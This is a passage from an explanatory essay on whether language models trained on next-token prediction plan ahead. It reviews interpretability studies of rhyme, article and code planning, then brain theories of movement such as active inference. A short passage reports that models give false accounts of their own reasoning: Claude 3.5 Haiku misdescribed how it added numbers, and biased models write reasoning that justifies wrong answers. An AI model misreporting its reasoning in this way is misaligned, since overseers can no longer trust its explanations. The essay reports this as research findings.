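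*Latent lookahead*, the method in *Thinking into the Future*, also changes what happens during generation. At selected positions, the network feeds its internal activity back into itself several times before producing a token. Training compares these steps with the tokens that actually come next, and the network can revise its estimate of the next token using its estimates of later ones. In a Sudoku, for example, a cell that could be 1 or 3 must be 1 if another cell in the same row can only be 3. On full nine-by-nine puzzles, accuracy rose from 12.5% to 35.5%. It stayed at 12.5% when the network had the same number of extra steps but they weren't trained on future tokens, so extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain. On mazes, the full method raised accuracy only from 18.5% to 21.5%.

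All three methods add something to the next-token loss, while other proposals replace it. The survey *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* describes diffusion models for text, which start from noise and refine all the positions in a passage over several rounds. It also lists designs such as Mamba as alternatives, but a network's design doesn't determine its training objective. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained Mamba on the ordinary next-token loss, and it failed on path-star graphs in the same way as the transformers.

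| Method | Next-token loss | How the model generates text |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed path | kept, with the tokens in a different order | one token at a time, from the goal back |
| Hidden answer | replaced by predicting the whole answer from the prompt | without reading its own earlier answer tokens |
| Multi-token prediction, as Huang and colleagues use it | kept as one of several terms | one token at a time |
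| Next-latent prediction | kept, with an added loss on internal activity | one token at a time, or several at once to save time |
| Latent lookahead | kept, with an added loss on internal steps | one token at a time, with extra internal steps |
| Diffusion | replaced | by refining a whole passage in rounds |

The large gains in these experiments come from puzzles that researchers chose because they require lookahead. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* has the best comparison for ordinary text, using models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens from educational web pages. Averaged over eight standard tests of language and knowledge, ordinary training scored 58.8%, multi-token prediction 58.7% and the better version of next-latent prediction 59.2%. The ordinary model was still the best at predicting the next token of similar web pages. Either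 such tests need little lookahead, or ordinary training on a lot of varied text already teaches most of the lookahead they need. Scores alone can't show which is true, because they don't measure what a model has computed before it writes a word.

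## Evidence of planning in trained language models

To find out what a model has computed before it writes a word, researchers use texts in which a later word restricts the earlier ones, such as rhyming couplets. The first line sets the sound that the second line must end on, but not the word, and the rest of the second line has to lead up to that word to make sense. A model could improvise the second line and pick the best available rhyme at the end, or it could choose the rhyme first and write towards it.

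### A carrot and a rabbit

In 2025, Anthropic published a study of how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku writes couplets. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers had expected it to improvise. To trace what had contributed to "rabbit", they used a second network trained to imitate Claude's internal calculations using features, which are units that each respond to something recognisable, such as a word or a sound. An important group of features was active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. Features for the sound of "grab it" had activated features for two candidate rhymes, "rabbit" and "habit".

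The second network only approximates the first, so the researchers checked the finding by changing the activity in Claude itself. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, Claude wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", which contains no comparison. They traced the word "like" in the original line back to the same "rabbit" features, which had promoted words that introduce comparisons. They could also make the line end in "green", which doesn't rhyme, by intervening at the line break. The same change at other tokens had no effect on the last word.

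The researchers then injected "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the line ended in the injected word 70% of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", Claude normally wrote about "the peaceful night". With "green" it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" it wrote about "the path of a lone white rabbit". Their examples of success also include a line that ended in "a timid hare", although the injected word was "rabbit".

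In the carrot couplet, the activity at the line break meets both conditions for latent planning, the third of the five levels, because it causes both the last word and the words leading up to it. Two candidate words were active at once, as one would expect if Claude were starting to compare futures (the fourth level). But the study doesn't show that Claude worked out how each line would turn out before it settled on one. Claude also doesn't always seem to plan. The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined, and they couldn't tell whether Claude had improvised the others or their tools had missed the features.

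### Steering the rhyme in other models

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) object that this evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from one model that outsiders cannot inspect. They devised a test that needs far fewer resources and applied it to 23 openly available models from four families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

Suppose they want to turn a rhyme on "-ing" into a rhyme on "-ight". They record a model's activity at the end of 85 first lines of each kind and calculate

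steering vector = 1.5 × (average activity for "-ight" lines − average activity for "-ing" lines)

They then give the model a new line ending in "-ing", add this vector to its activity at a single token, and let it write the second line. After "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", the model Gemma 2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". With the vector added, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The two versions differ from the third word on, well before the rhyme.

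Across ten rhyme sounds, most of the steered models produced the new rhyme about as often as they produced the correct rhyme without steering. Only the models that were worst at rhyming produced it much less often. Larger models rhymed more reliably than smaller ones, and instruction-tuned models rhymed more reliably than their base versions.

The researchers could steer all 23 models at the last word of the first line. At the line break, where Anthropic had found Claude's plans, steering had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Steering at the last word can change the rhyme even if the model has no plan, because a model that improvises can still use that word when it needs a rhyme. If steering makes its activity at "wing" resemble the activity at a word ending in "-ight", it may later retrieve the wrong sound. The line break has no sound of its own, so if rhyme information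 has an effect from there, the network must have moved it there first.

### Information that a network holds but doesn't use

*Where's the Plan?* tests how well probes at the line break of a couplet can predict the rhyme in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. On ordinary text, a probe predicting the token eight places ahead did no better than a guess based on how common each token is. In couplets, the rhyme came about eight tokens after the line break on average, but a probe at the line break predicted it far better than the ordinary-text probe predicted its token. In the largest model of each family, the line-break probe also did clearly better than a probe at the first token of the second line, even though that token is closer to the rhyme. In Gemma 3, this lead grew from 11 percentage points in the smallest model to 38 in the largest.

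From the probes alone, one would conclude that large models in all three families store a planned rhyme at the line break. The researchers then tested this by patching. They took pairs of first lines that differed only in the last word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and "She felt a sudden sense of fear". They copied the activity at one token from the "fear" version into the "fright" version and checked whether the second line now rhymed with "fear". In one successful case, the model wrote "and hoped that someone would appear". With five pairs of lines and 20 attempts at each, the new rhyme appeared this often:

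| Model | Activity replaced at the last word | Activity replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

The figure for the line break was never above 7% in the ten models not listed here. Only Gemma 3 27B made much use of the information at the line break.

A probe can find a rhyme that the network doesn't use. At each token, a transformer gathers information from earlier tokens, and this is likely to include the most recent word. If the first line of a couplet ends in "fright", the activity at the line break is therefore likely to contain information about that word, and a probe can learn which rhymes tend to follow it. But at the end of the second line, the network can get this information directly from "fright" instead of from the line break. In that case, a probe could predict the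 rhyme from the activity at the line break, but changing that activity would not change the rhyme. Researchers also train the probe to give the right answer, so its success partly reflects what the probe has learned to do with the activity.

The probe results therefore show readable activity, the weakest of the five levels. The patching result for Gemma 3 27B shows causal activity as well. Replacing the last word's activity changes the rhyme in the early layers but stops doing so around layer 30 of 62, just as replacing the activity at the line break starts to change it. The researchers traced this shift to five attention heads. Replacing only what these heads carried from the last word to the line break changed the rhyme in 57% of attempts, compared with 63% for replacing all the activity at the line break in the best single layer. These figures are rough because the test used only five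 pairs of lines, and the 63% could plausibly be anything from 48% to 78%.

Even in Gemma 3 27B, the line break isn't the only route by which the rhyme reaches later tokens. The model could still rhyme when Maar and colleagues prevented those tokens from drawing on either the line break or the last word before it, and failed only when they blocked both. *Where's the Plan?* also leaves open whether the model normally reads the rhyme at the line break or does so only when a researcher has put a different rhyme there.

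The objection to probes applies more strongly to claims about whole answers. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025) describes probes that use a model's activity on the prompt, before it has written anything, to predict six properties of its response: its length, the number of reasoning steps, the choices characters make in a story, the answer to a multiple-choice question, how confident the answer is and whether it agrees with the facts. Fairly small probes were enough, which suggests that the information is easy to extract. The study calls this planning, but Hanna and Ameisen reject all claims of planning that rest on probes alone. A request for a detailed proof, for example, usually gets a long answer, so a probe could predict the length from the model's representation of the request, even if the model had no internal representation of a target length. Without a test that changes the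 activity, this is again the weakest level of evidence.

### Traces of a path not taken

To compare possible futures, a network must represent more than one. *Internal Planning in Language Models* tested whether a network's activity contains information about correct answers it doesn't give. The researchers trained small transformers to find a path through a graph from a start to a goal. Each graph had two correct paths, which shared no intermediate nodes, and one incorrect decoy path.

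Instead of training a probe to predict a path, they compressed the network's activity before it answered into one of a limited number of codes, and did the same for the paths. They then calculated the mutual information between the two, which measures how much knowing one code tells you about the other:

I(A; B) = sum of P(a, b) × log[P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))], over all pairs of codes *a* and *b*

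If the codes are unrelated, P(a, b) equals P(a) × P(b), so every logarithm is 0 and the sum is 0. The more often particular codes occur together, the larger the sum.

Before a network trained on the ordinary next-token loss solved a short puzzle, its activity shared 7.6 times as much information with the correct path it did not take as with the decoy. On longer puzzles, the ratio was only 1.45. Training the network to predict several upcoming tokens at once gave ratios of 6.3 on short puzzles and 1.8 on longer ones, so neither objective consistently produced a higher ratio.

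The kind of task made a much larger difference. In the short puzzles, the network's activity before the answer contained more information about the second intermediate node on the path than about the first, as expected if the network worked backwards from the goal. When the same kind of network learned to write strings that follow an artificial grammar, the information its activity shared with the output fell to about a fifth of its initial value by the tenth token. These networks seem to prepare far ahead only when the task requires it, which fits what Wu and colleagues found when they compared arithmetic with ordinary text.

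These results could come from a network that keeps two correct paths available, or from one that merely marks which nodes connect to the goal, since the nodes on both correct paths do and those on a decoy path need not. The results are suggestive, but the researchers measured statistical association and did not alter the activity, so they can't say whether the information about the unused path influenced the choice.

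### Does the rhyme shape the rest of the line?

If a model plans its rhymes, the chosen rhyme should affect the words before it. Maar and colleagues measured this by taking second lines that a model had written, removing the first line and the final word, and asking the model to fill in that word. For example, the model had written "And stood for years, enduring every trick" to rhyme with "brick". If it had prepared for the rhyme, the words before "trick" should favour an ending that rhymes with "brick", even without the first line. All the models produced the original rhyme sound more often than chance. When lines had been written under steering, the models likewise tended to produce the new rhyme.

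Hanna and Ameisen found weaker evidence of planning in couplets. They gave 985 first lines to Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The largest model produced a full rhyme about 60% of the time, or about 80% if matching vowels counted (as in "craze" and "page"). Like Anthropic's researchers, they used features to trace how the models rhymed. In one couplet, Qwen3 14B followed "Fury burns where calm once stayed" with "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". There was little sign of a plan when it began the second line. About halfway through, features that respond to the approaching end of a line of verse became active. These caused the network to retrieve the sound of "stayed" from the end of the first line, and the representation of that sound remained active until the model produced "laid".

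Hanna and Ameisen weakened the features for the old sound at the end of the first line and strengthened those for a new one, which made the larger models rhyme with the new sound about 40% of the time. This is the forward half of latent planning. To test the backward half, they removed the last word from the steered lines and from the original lines, and had the steered model complete both. If steering had made the model write towards the new rhyme, it should have completed the steered lines with that rhyme more often, but it did so about equally often for both.

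Maar and colleagues' test can detect a weaker influence on the second line's wording than Hanna and Ameisen's can. Hanna and Ameisen's model still had the first line in its context, and the researchers were still steering it, so it could get the new sound without any help from the second line. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, which left the wording of the second as the only clue. But their test can't show how early the influence began. If a model starts to prepare only when it writes "in the", it will still reproduce the final "night" more often than chance.

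Other observations suggest that the preparation does often start late. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that read the rhyme from the end of the first line. Replacing the output of those two heads alone reproduced between 59% and 93% of the effect of steering in four couplets. The heads attend to the first line throughout the second, but usually have much effect only towards the end of the second line. In Qwen3 14B, Hanna and Ameisen found a few features that promoted a particular word shortly before it appeared, such as "night" before "in the night". Only a small minority of couplets involved such features. When Hanna and Ameisen activated features of this kind while a model was continuing a simple children's story, it sometimes wrote the whole phrase, and larger models did so more often. So the models show some latent planning in verse, mostly over a few words,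 and Claude's "rabbit" is still the clearest case of a model preparing a whole line.

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot line to Gemma 2 2B, a much smaller model than most of those above. The model completed the rhyme with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". The researchers examined the activity behind each word and found no sign of a plan. Some features responded to sounds like the one at the end of "grab it", and others to expressions of compulsion such as "had to". Together these features led to "habit", but only when the model reached the last word. This is only one couplet, but it shows that a model can write a line that looks planned without having planned it.

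### One word ahead

Planning is easier to establish over a shorter distance. Hanna and Ameisen tested for it with sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which continue with "a" or "an". The two smallest Qwen3 models always chose "a", which is more common in English. Accuracy on the "an" sentences rose steadily with model size after that, and the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of them right.

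The smaller models failed even though they could work out the answer. In a similar test with "is" and "are", they could do the subtraction but did not use the result to choose the verb, and wrote "there are 1 dog".

Hanna and Ameisen then looked for features that represented the coming noun at the word "is". Switching these features off in sentences that a model had got right made it less likely to write "an". Making them five times as strong in sentences that a model had got wrong made it much more likely to write "an", and this worked even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Strengthening random features did not help. None of these changes had much effect on sentences that needed "a". The models seem to write "a" by default and to use the coming noun only when the sentence needs "an".

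The "accountant" features act largely through intermediate features, some of which specifically promote "a" or "an". When the researchers changed the "accountant" features while holding all the other features fixed, the effects became much weaker. This counts against the simpler explanation that "accountant" and "an" are so closely associated that a feature for one directly promotes the other. It is good evidence for latent planning at a distance of one word.

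Maar and colleagues ran a related experiment with questions whose answers need different articles, such as "an elephant" and "a whale". They steered each model from one noun towards the other at the question mark. In all 23 models, including those with only a billion parameters, the noun changed and the article changed with it. They conclude that such planning is universal and starts in smaller models than people had thought.

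The two experiments set different standards, which may be why this result and the Qwen3 results seem to conflict. Hanna and Ameisen tested whether a model chooses the rarer article correctly on its own. Maar and colleagues tested whether steering a model towards a different noun makes the matching article more frequent. They selected questions that were easy for small models and showed the model two solved examples, one with "a" and one with "an". Their steering vector contains everything that differs on average between questions about elephants and questions about whales. That could include a direct bias towards "an" or "a", which might change the article without involving the noun. Hanna and Ameisen's features are more specific, so their result is the safer guide to how well small models plan, although the 23-model result is hard to explain if small models do not plan at all.

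Hanna and Ameisen suggest that larger models plan when smaller ones don't because planning is hard to learn. A network has to represent the later word and also learn, separately for each kind of text, how to prepare for it. For example, choosing "an" before "accountant" requires different machinery from writing a line that leads to "rabbit". A small network may first find easier ways to lower its loss. Teacher forcing may further reduce the pressure to plan. Hanna and Ameisen expect that reinforcement learning, in which a model has to deal with the consequences of its own choices, would encourage planning more. Maar and colleagues found that planning scores rise with instruction tuning, which shows that later training can matter but isn't a specific test of reinforcement learning.

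### Planning in computer code

Programs are full of choices that make sense only in view of what comes later. Nainani and colleagues took 60 short Python tasks that the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B could solve, and looked for planning with a strict procedure. They count a model as planning for a later word if, at an earlier position, it has a feature that promotes that word, and if suppressing the feature

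- changes the very next token,
- changes at least one token between that one and the later word, and
- removes the later word from the output.

In one task, the model had to write a Python program that sorts a list of pairs by their second element, which Python numbers "1" because it counts from zero. Just before the model wrote the comma that introduces the sorting instruction, a feature promoting "1" was already active. Suppressing the feature made the model close the bracket instead of writing the comma, so the program sorted the list incorrectly. The comma therefore depended on the "1" that the model was going to write several tokens later.

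By these standards, the model planned in 13 of the 60 tasks and improvised in 11. The other 36 did not clearly fit either group. Sometimes the later word was already in the prompt, so the model might only have been copying it. In other cases, suppressing the feature made the model write nonsense, so the intervention disrupted something, but not necessarily a plan.

The 13 positive cases count as latent planning, but some details give reason for caution. In another task, the model had to compute tetrahedral numbers (1, 4, 10, 20 and so on), which are given by the formula n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. A feature promoting the "2" in this formula was active before the model wrote the first bracket, and when the researchers suppressed it, the model tried a different method that failed. Nainani and colleagues trace this plan back to the word "find", near the start of the prompt. If the prompt had the usual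 form, "Write a function to find ...", the activity at "find" could not depend on the word "tetrahedral", which came later, so it can hardly be a plan to use this formula. The researchers also acknowledge that some features respond to several unrelated things, so a feature that promotes "2" may have other functions too.

They also compared this model with the version that had only been pretrained. The pretrained version solved all 11 of the tasks in which the tuned model had improvised, but only 7 of the 13 in which it had planned. On tetrahedral numbers, the pretrained version had features for two formulas. Some promoted the correct "2", and others promoted a minus sign from a wrong formula, which the model followed. When the researchers suppressed the minus sign, it wrote the correct program. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning improves planning that pretraining has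 already produced. The sample is small, but next-token training apparently did teach this model to plan. The two competing formulas also look like alternatives between which a planner might choose. However, a wrong plan that prevails because its features are stronger is different from one that the model has evaluated and chosen.

### Plans written out as text

A model can also write out a plan, such as an outline for an essay or a list of steps for a program, before it starts the task. Every later forward pass takes the plan as input, so the model can follow it without storing it anywhere else.

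Earlier models were often bad at writing plans. In 2023, Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues tested language models on problems such as Blocksworld, which involves rearranging stacks of blocks into a given order one block at a time, and found that many of the models' plans did not work. Maar and colleagues cite this among several studies that found such written planning to be limited. They also discuss an argument by Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues (2024) that a system that spends the same time on every token can't be reasoning in a principled way on its own.

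Merrill and Sabharwal's results on transformers show that a single forward pass does have a limit of this kind. The limit matters for problems that need an ever longer chain of steps, but choosing a rhyme or an article needs only a few. Maar and colleagues reply that models could still plan by simple rules of thumb, as people do when they speak, even though people are also poor at planning in general. Writing out intermediate steps also eases the limit, and developers now train models to solve problems this way, so failures from 2023 are a poor guide to what current models can do.

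Suppose a model given a long programming task writes down two possible designs, works out in writing where each would cause trouble, and chooses one. The system as a whole has then compared futures, which is the fourth level, by predicting one token at a time. If the plan works on a new problem, that is strong evidence that next-token output doesn't prevent planning. It tells us much less about any single forward pass, because each pass might look only a few words ahead while the written text stores the options and the results so far. Conversely, a model that writes a bad plan for moving blocks may still look ahead within a pass, for example by choosing "an" because it is going to write "accountant".

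A model's written reasoning can also misdescribe the calculation that produced its answer. In the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers asked the model for 36 + 59 and then how it had arrived at 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, as children are taught to do. Inside the network, the researchers had found two parallel calculations, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other working out its last digit. The model had learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, and explaining it is a separate skill from adding.

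Maar and colleagues see another mismatch of this kind as a sign of hidden planning. When researchers bias a model towards a wrong answer, it often writes a chain of reasoning that justifies that answer, and newer reasoning models do this too. They argue that the model must have been considering the answer before it wrote the reasons, which then lead up to it as a line of verse leads up to its rhyme. This is plausible, and the model would be planning much further ahead than in a couplet. But where the wrong answer is in the prompt, the model can look back at it whenever it writes the next step, just as Qwen3 looks back at "stayed". The chain of reasoning alone therefore doesn't show whether the model settled on the answer in advance or kept returning to the hint.

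## How the brain uses prediction to move the body

The parity argument rests on the claim that brains predict their own next signals, including those that movement causes. This claim can describe a person reaching for a cup in three ways. Her brain may send a command to the muscles and predict how the movement will feel. It may send no command, only a prediction of how the arm should feel, and reflexes in the spinal cord then move the arm until the prediction is true. Or an outside observer may describe her brain as a system that emits motor signals one after another, each with a probability that depends on the earlier ones.

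Seen from outside, a brain does emit its next motor signal, but this describes only the form of its output and fits anything that produces a series of outputs. The chain rule of probability holds for the nerve signals of a twitch as well as those of a planned reach. The predicting may also happen outside the brain. *Predictions not commands* (Adams, Shipp and Friston, 2012) mentions an experiment in which electrodes in a monkey's motor cortex controlled a robotic arm. A computer worked out the intended movement from the activity of many neurons, but this does not show that the neurons were predicting anything.

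### Predicting how a movement will feel

Nerve signals take time to travel, and muscles take time to respond. *Embodied sensorimotor control* (2025), a review of models of movement, attributes the brain's need for prediction to these delays. If an elbow is bending at 200 degrees per second and the brain's information about it is 50 milliseconds old, that information is off by 10 degrees. A brain that relied on it alone would keep correcting for a position the arm had already left.

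In the standard account, the brain keeps a copy of each motor command, called an efference copy. A forward model uses this copy to predict the sensory result of the command, and the brain compares the prediction with the sensation that arrives. If the two match, the brain weakens the sensation, so touches from outside the body stand out.

This could explain why people cannot tickle themselves. In 1998, Sarah-Jayne Blakemore, Daniel Wolpert and Chris Frith scanned people's brains while they felt a touch on the palm that either they or an experimenter produced. The areas of cortex that process touch responded less when people produced the touch themselves. The cerebellum was less active during movements that caused a touch than during movements that did not, and the researchers suggested that it helps predict the touch. Later studies found this weakening in nearly everyone tested, and *The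 extraordinary enigma of ordinary tickle behavior* (2025) puts the figure at 98%.

Expectation alone does not seem to explain why self-touch feels weaker. Knoetsch and Zimmermann (2021), in *The spatial specificity of sensory attenuation for self-touch*, point out that another person's touch still tickles when one knows it is coming. *Temporal adaptation of sensory attenuation for self-touch* (2023) describes an experiment by Kilteni and colleagues in which a self-touch felt weaker only if people made the movement actively. So the motor command seems to matter, as the forward model requires. The weakening also fades as the movement and the touch get further apart in time or space, according to *The roles of vision and proprioception in spatial tuning of sensory attenuation* (2025), and Knoetsch and Zimmermann found that it differs even between neighbouring fingers.

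Other evidence suggests a cruder mechanism. *The human tickle response and mechanisms of self-tickle suppression* (2022) reports that another person's tickling also felt weaker when people touched themselves at the same time, although a forward model should predict only the effects of one's own movement. The researchers suggest that self-touch inhibits touch sensations more generally and that an exact prediction may not be necessary.

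Even if the brain does use forward models, they only aid movement. A forward model predicts the result of a command but does not choose the command. In the standard account, an inverse model does that by working backwards from the desired result to the muscle activity that would produce it. Forward models are therefore good evidence that brains predict, but they don't show that brains only predict.

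### Predictions that reflexes make true

According to a more radical theory, active inference, movement itself results from a prediction. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues developed it from predictive processing, in which the brain predicts its input and uses the errors to correct itself. An error is a difference between a prediction and a sensation, so the brain can remove it by changing the prediction, which is perception, or by moving to change the sensation, which is action.

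According to Adams and colleagues, the motor cortex sends the spinal cord predictions about proprioception, the sense of the body's position that comes from receptors in the muscles, tendons and joints. They use the knee-jerk reflex to explain how these predictions produce movement. When a doctor taps the tendon below the knee, the thigh muscle stretches. Receptors in the muscle signal the stretch to the spinal cord, where motor neurons make the muscle contract until the signal returns to normal. In a voluntary movement, the brain instead changes the predicted signal, and the muscle contracts until the actual signal matches the prediction.

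Suppose an elbow is bent at 30 degrees and the brain predicts the sensations of 90 degrees. The error is 60 degrees. If the reflex closes half of the remaining gap at each step, then

new angle = old angle + 0.5 × (predicted angle − old angle)

The elbow moves to 60, then 75, then 82.5 degrees, and after six steps it is within one degree of 90. The spinal cord only has to reduce the difference, so the brain does not have to calculate a force for each muscle. The factor of 0.5 is the reflex's gain. In active inference, the gain depends on precision, which is the confidence the brain assigns to an error. With a gain of 0.9, the first step would take the elbow to 84 degrees.

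Parr, Ramstead and Friston (2025), in *Priors and proprioceptive predictions*, explain that a "prediction" here is what the brain's model of the body and the world implies the senses should register at this moment. It need not concern the future. In the example, the prediction of 90 degrees is false at first and becomes true because the brain made the prediction.

The brain could also remove the same error without moving the arm, by revising its prediction. If it revised the prediction by half the gap at each step, the prediction would fall from 90 degrees to 60, 45 and then 37.5 while the arm stayed at 30. This should happen in perception, when someone who thought her arm was bent feels that it is straight. If the arm and the prediction both moved by half the gap at the same time, they would meet at 60 degrees. The error would then be zero, but the arm would stop 30 degrees short of the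 original prediction.

For the arm to reach 90 degrees, the brain has to keep its prediction even though the senses contradict it. The theory therefore requires the brain to discount present sensation when a movement begins. *Cycles of Discourse, Speech Dysfluency, and Active Inference* (2026), which applies the theory to speech, describes this as holding a briefly false belief that one is already moving. In the elbow example, the arm gets to about 85 degrees if the brain revises its prediction by only 5% of the gap at each step, and approaches 90 if the brain doesn't revise it at all.

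Adams and colleagues explain how the brain could discount sensation without disabling the reflex, which depends on sensation. They assume two comparisons, one in the spinal cord that drives the muscles and one higher up that informs perception. Different mechanisms set the gain of each, so the brain could turn down the second and leave the first alone.

Discounting also gives a different explanation of why self-touch feels weak. *The Sensation Modulating Network* (2026) notes that active inference explains the weakening by lower precision, so the effect that Blakemore, Wolpert and Frith measured does not count against the theory. A general discount fits the finding that touching oneself makes someone else's tickling feel weaker. It fits less easily with weakening that differs from one finger to the next, unless the brain can discount each finger's sensations separately.

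### Does the motor cortex send predictions?

Adams and colleagues looked for ways to tell predictions from commands. A command to a muscle should have much the same effect wherever the arm is, whereas a prediction of where the arm will be should produce different muscle activity from different starting points. When researchers stimulated points in a monkey's motor cortex, either the biceps or the triceps became active, depending on how far the arm was bent. Half a second of stimulation moved the arm to a particular place wherever it started. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that this result is controversial, because such long stimulation is unnatural and may override the cortex's normal activity.

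They also compared the wiring of the motor system with that of the visual system. In the visual system, connections that carry information up from the senses strongly drive the neurons they reach, while downward connections mostly adjust how neurons respond. If the motor cortex sent commands, its downward connections should strongly drive the neurons they reach. In one experiment on monkeys, stimulating a higher sensory area produced responses in 90% of the motor-cortex neurons tested. Stimulating the premotor cortex, which is above the motor cortex in the hierarchy, produced responses in only 30%, although it has more neurons connecting to the motor cortex. These results fit the theory, but the layers of cortex where the connections start fit it less well.

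Parr and colleagues add evidence from patients. After damage to the main pathway from the motor cortex to the spinal cord, such as from a stroke, reflexes become unusually brisk. This makes sense if the pathway normally lowers their gain. People who have lost proprioception sometimes make slow, wandering movements with outstretched arms when they close their eyes, as if predictions were reaching the muscles without sensory feedback to check them against. Other explanations are possible. Supporters of an older theory attribute the stiffness after a stroke to a change in the muscle length at which the reflex starts, rather than in its gain.

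Most research on active inference has concerned hand movements and vision, and *Active inference and speech motor control* (2026) describes the theory as still under debate even in those areas. Signals from the motor cortex depend on context and may specify where a movement should end, but the evidence doesn't establish that they are predictions in the theory's sense.

### Where goals and plans come in

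The elbow example explains how the arm gets to 90 degrees but not why the brain predicted 90. Adams and colleagues say only that some predictions are inborn and most are learned. They describe the goal of a movement as "a fixed entity" that is relatively resistant to change. If something knocks the arm off course, the motor system changes its predictions for the positions in between but keeps its prediction for the final position. This is a little like intention in Bratman's sense, although a reach for a cup lasts only about a second and may involve no deliberation.

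*The phantastic organ* (Friston and Parr, 2026), the latest review of the theory, distinguishes "mere active inference" from planning. It illustrates mere active inference with a simulated arm that writes shapes like the letters "j" and "a". The arm's model contains a repeating sequence of locations that attract the finger one after another, and simulated reflexes fulfil the resulting predictions. The arm produces a complicated movement without evaluating any alternative.

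To plan, a system needs a model that includes the consequences of its actions, and several possible courses of action to compare. Active inference gives each course of action a score, the expected free energy, and lower scores are better:

expected free energy = risk + ambiguity

Risk measures how far the outcomes that a course of action would probably bring differ from the preferred ones:

risk = sum of P(outcome if chosen) × log[P(outcome if chosen) / P(preferred outcome)], over all outcomes

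Suppose someone wants coffee and has two mugs. The left mug has a 50% chance of containing coffee and the right mug an 80% chance. Otherwise they contain tea. The theory expresses her preference as a prediction that she has a 90% chance of tasting coffee and a 10% chance of tasting tea. The risk is then 0.51 for the left mug and 0.04 for the right.

Ambiguity measures how uncertain her sensations would be even if she knew the true situation. It is zero here if coffee and tea taste different. If a bad cold made either drink taste like coffee half the time, it would be 0.69 for both mugs. This term favours actions that give clear information, such as looking into the mugs in good light.

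The softmax formula then turns the scores into probabilities, giving the lower score the higher probability. Without the cold, she has a 61% chance of taking the right mug. The theory represents greater confidence in the brain's plans by multiplying the scores. Multiplying them by 5, for example, raises the chance to 91%. Friston and Parr connect this confidence with the brain chemical dopamine. They point out that medication that acts on dopamine reduces slowness in people with Parkinson's disease before they could have learned anything new. In their view, this is hard to explain if dopamine only signals errors in predicting rewards.

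Choosing a mug in this way would be planning at the fourth of the five levels, the comparison of futures. But minimising the error in present sensations is not enough for this. The system also needs a model of what its actions lead to, and preferences that it treats as predictions but does not revise like other predictions. If she adjusted the 0.9 to match her experience, a week of getting tea by mistake would make her prefer tea. Her goal counts as a prediction in the theory, but it can guide her actions only because it stays fixed when it turns out wrong.

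### Optimal feedback control

The main rival theory is optimal feedback control, which Emanuel Todorov and Michael Jordan proposed in 2002. A hand can reach a cup along infinitely many paths, yet people's reaches are very similar. *Embodied sensorimotor control* explains how a cost function can select among the paths. The function adds up penalties for what a movement should avoid, such as missing the target or wasting effort. In this theory, the brain uses the way of moving with the lowest expected total.

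The result is a rule that gives the next motor command for any state of the body. The brain still has to predict, because sensory information is late and noisy. *Unsupervised Adaptation of Brain-Machine Interface Decoders* (2012) describes how such models estimate the body's state from sensory feedback together with a copy of the motor command. The two theories use prediction differently:

| | Optimal feedback control | Active inference |
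|---|---|---|
| Signal from the motor cortex | motor commands | predicted sensations |
| Main use of prediction | estimating the state of the body | setting a target for reflexes |
| Form of the goal | a cost to minimise | a prediction to fulfil |
| Conversion into muscle activity | by the brain's control rule | by reflexes |

A brain that followed optimal feedback control would correct only errors that threaten the goal. *Task-dependent responses to muscle vibration during reaching* (2018) compares this to steering a boat, where a gust of wind calls for a firmer correction in a narrow channel than on the open sea.

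*Optimal Task-Dependent Changes of Bimanual Feedback Control and Adaptation* (2007) tested this idea. Ten people reached with both hands at once. In one condition, each hand moved its own cursor to its own target. In the other, a single cursor showed the average position of the two hands. On half the trials, a force pushed one hand sideways.

Suppose the force pushes the left hand 2 centimetres off course. If each hand has its own cursor, only the left hand needs to correct. If the hands share one cursor, it is off by 1 centimetre, and either hand can help to bring it back. The theory assumes that effort grows with the square of the motor command. In rough terms, correcting the error with the left hand alone would take an effort of 2² = 4, but moving each hand 1 centimetre would take a total of 1² + 1² = 2. So the right hand should help only when the hands share a cursor. The participants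 changed their corrections between the two conditions as the theory predicted.

Active inference could describe the same behaviour by making the fixed prediction about the cursor rather than the hands, but something would still have to divide the correction between the hands. *Embodied skillful performance* (2021) raises a related objection, that replacing commands with predictions only seems to solve the hardest problem of motor control, which is getting from a goal to one of the many patterns of muscle activity that would achieve it. Adams and colleagues argue that the brain's model translates a predicted location into predicted sensations from the muscles, and that the last step is then almost trivial, because a muscle only has to contract until its receptors give the predicted signal. This answers the objection well for the last step, but the brain still has to choose among possible movements,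 so its model must do much of what the cost function does in the rival theory.

Another objection is that reflexes react to outdated information. Parr and colleagues answer that the nervous system can represent a movement's speed and acceleration as well as its position. If the latest signal is 50 milliseconds old and shows the elbow at 60 degrees, moving at 200 degrees per second, the best simple estimate of the present angle is 60 + 200 × 0.05 = 70 degrees. This extrapolation is a forecast in the ordinary sense, though only over a fraction of a second.

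### The dark-room problem

If brains try to avoid surprising sensations, it seems people should find a dark, quiet room and stay there, since almost nothing surprising would happen. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses this objection in the form of a conversation.

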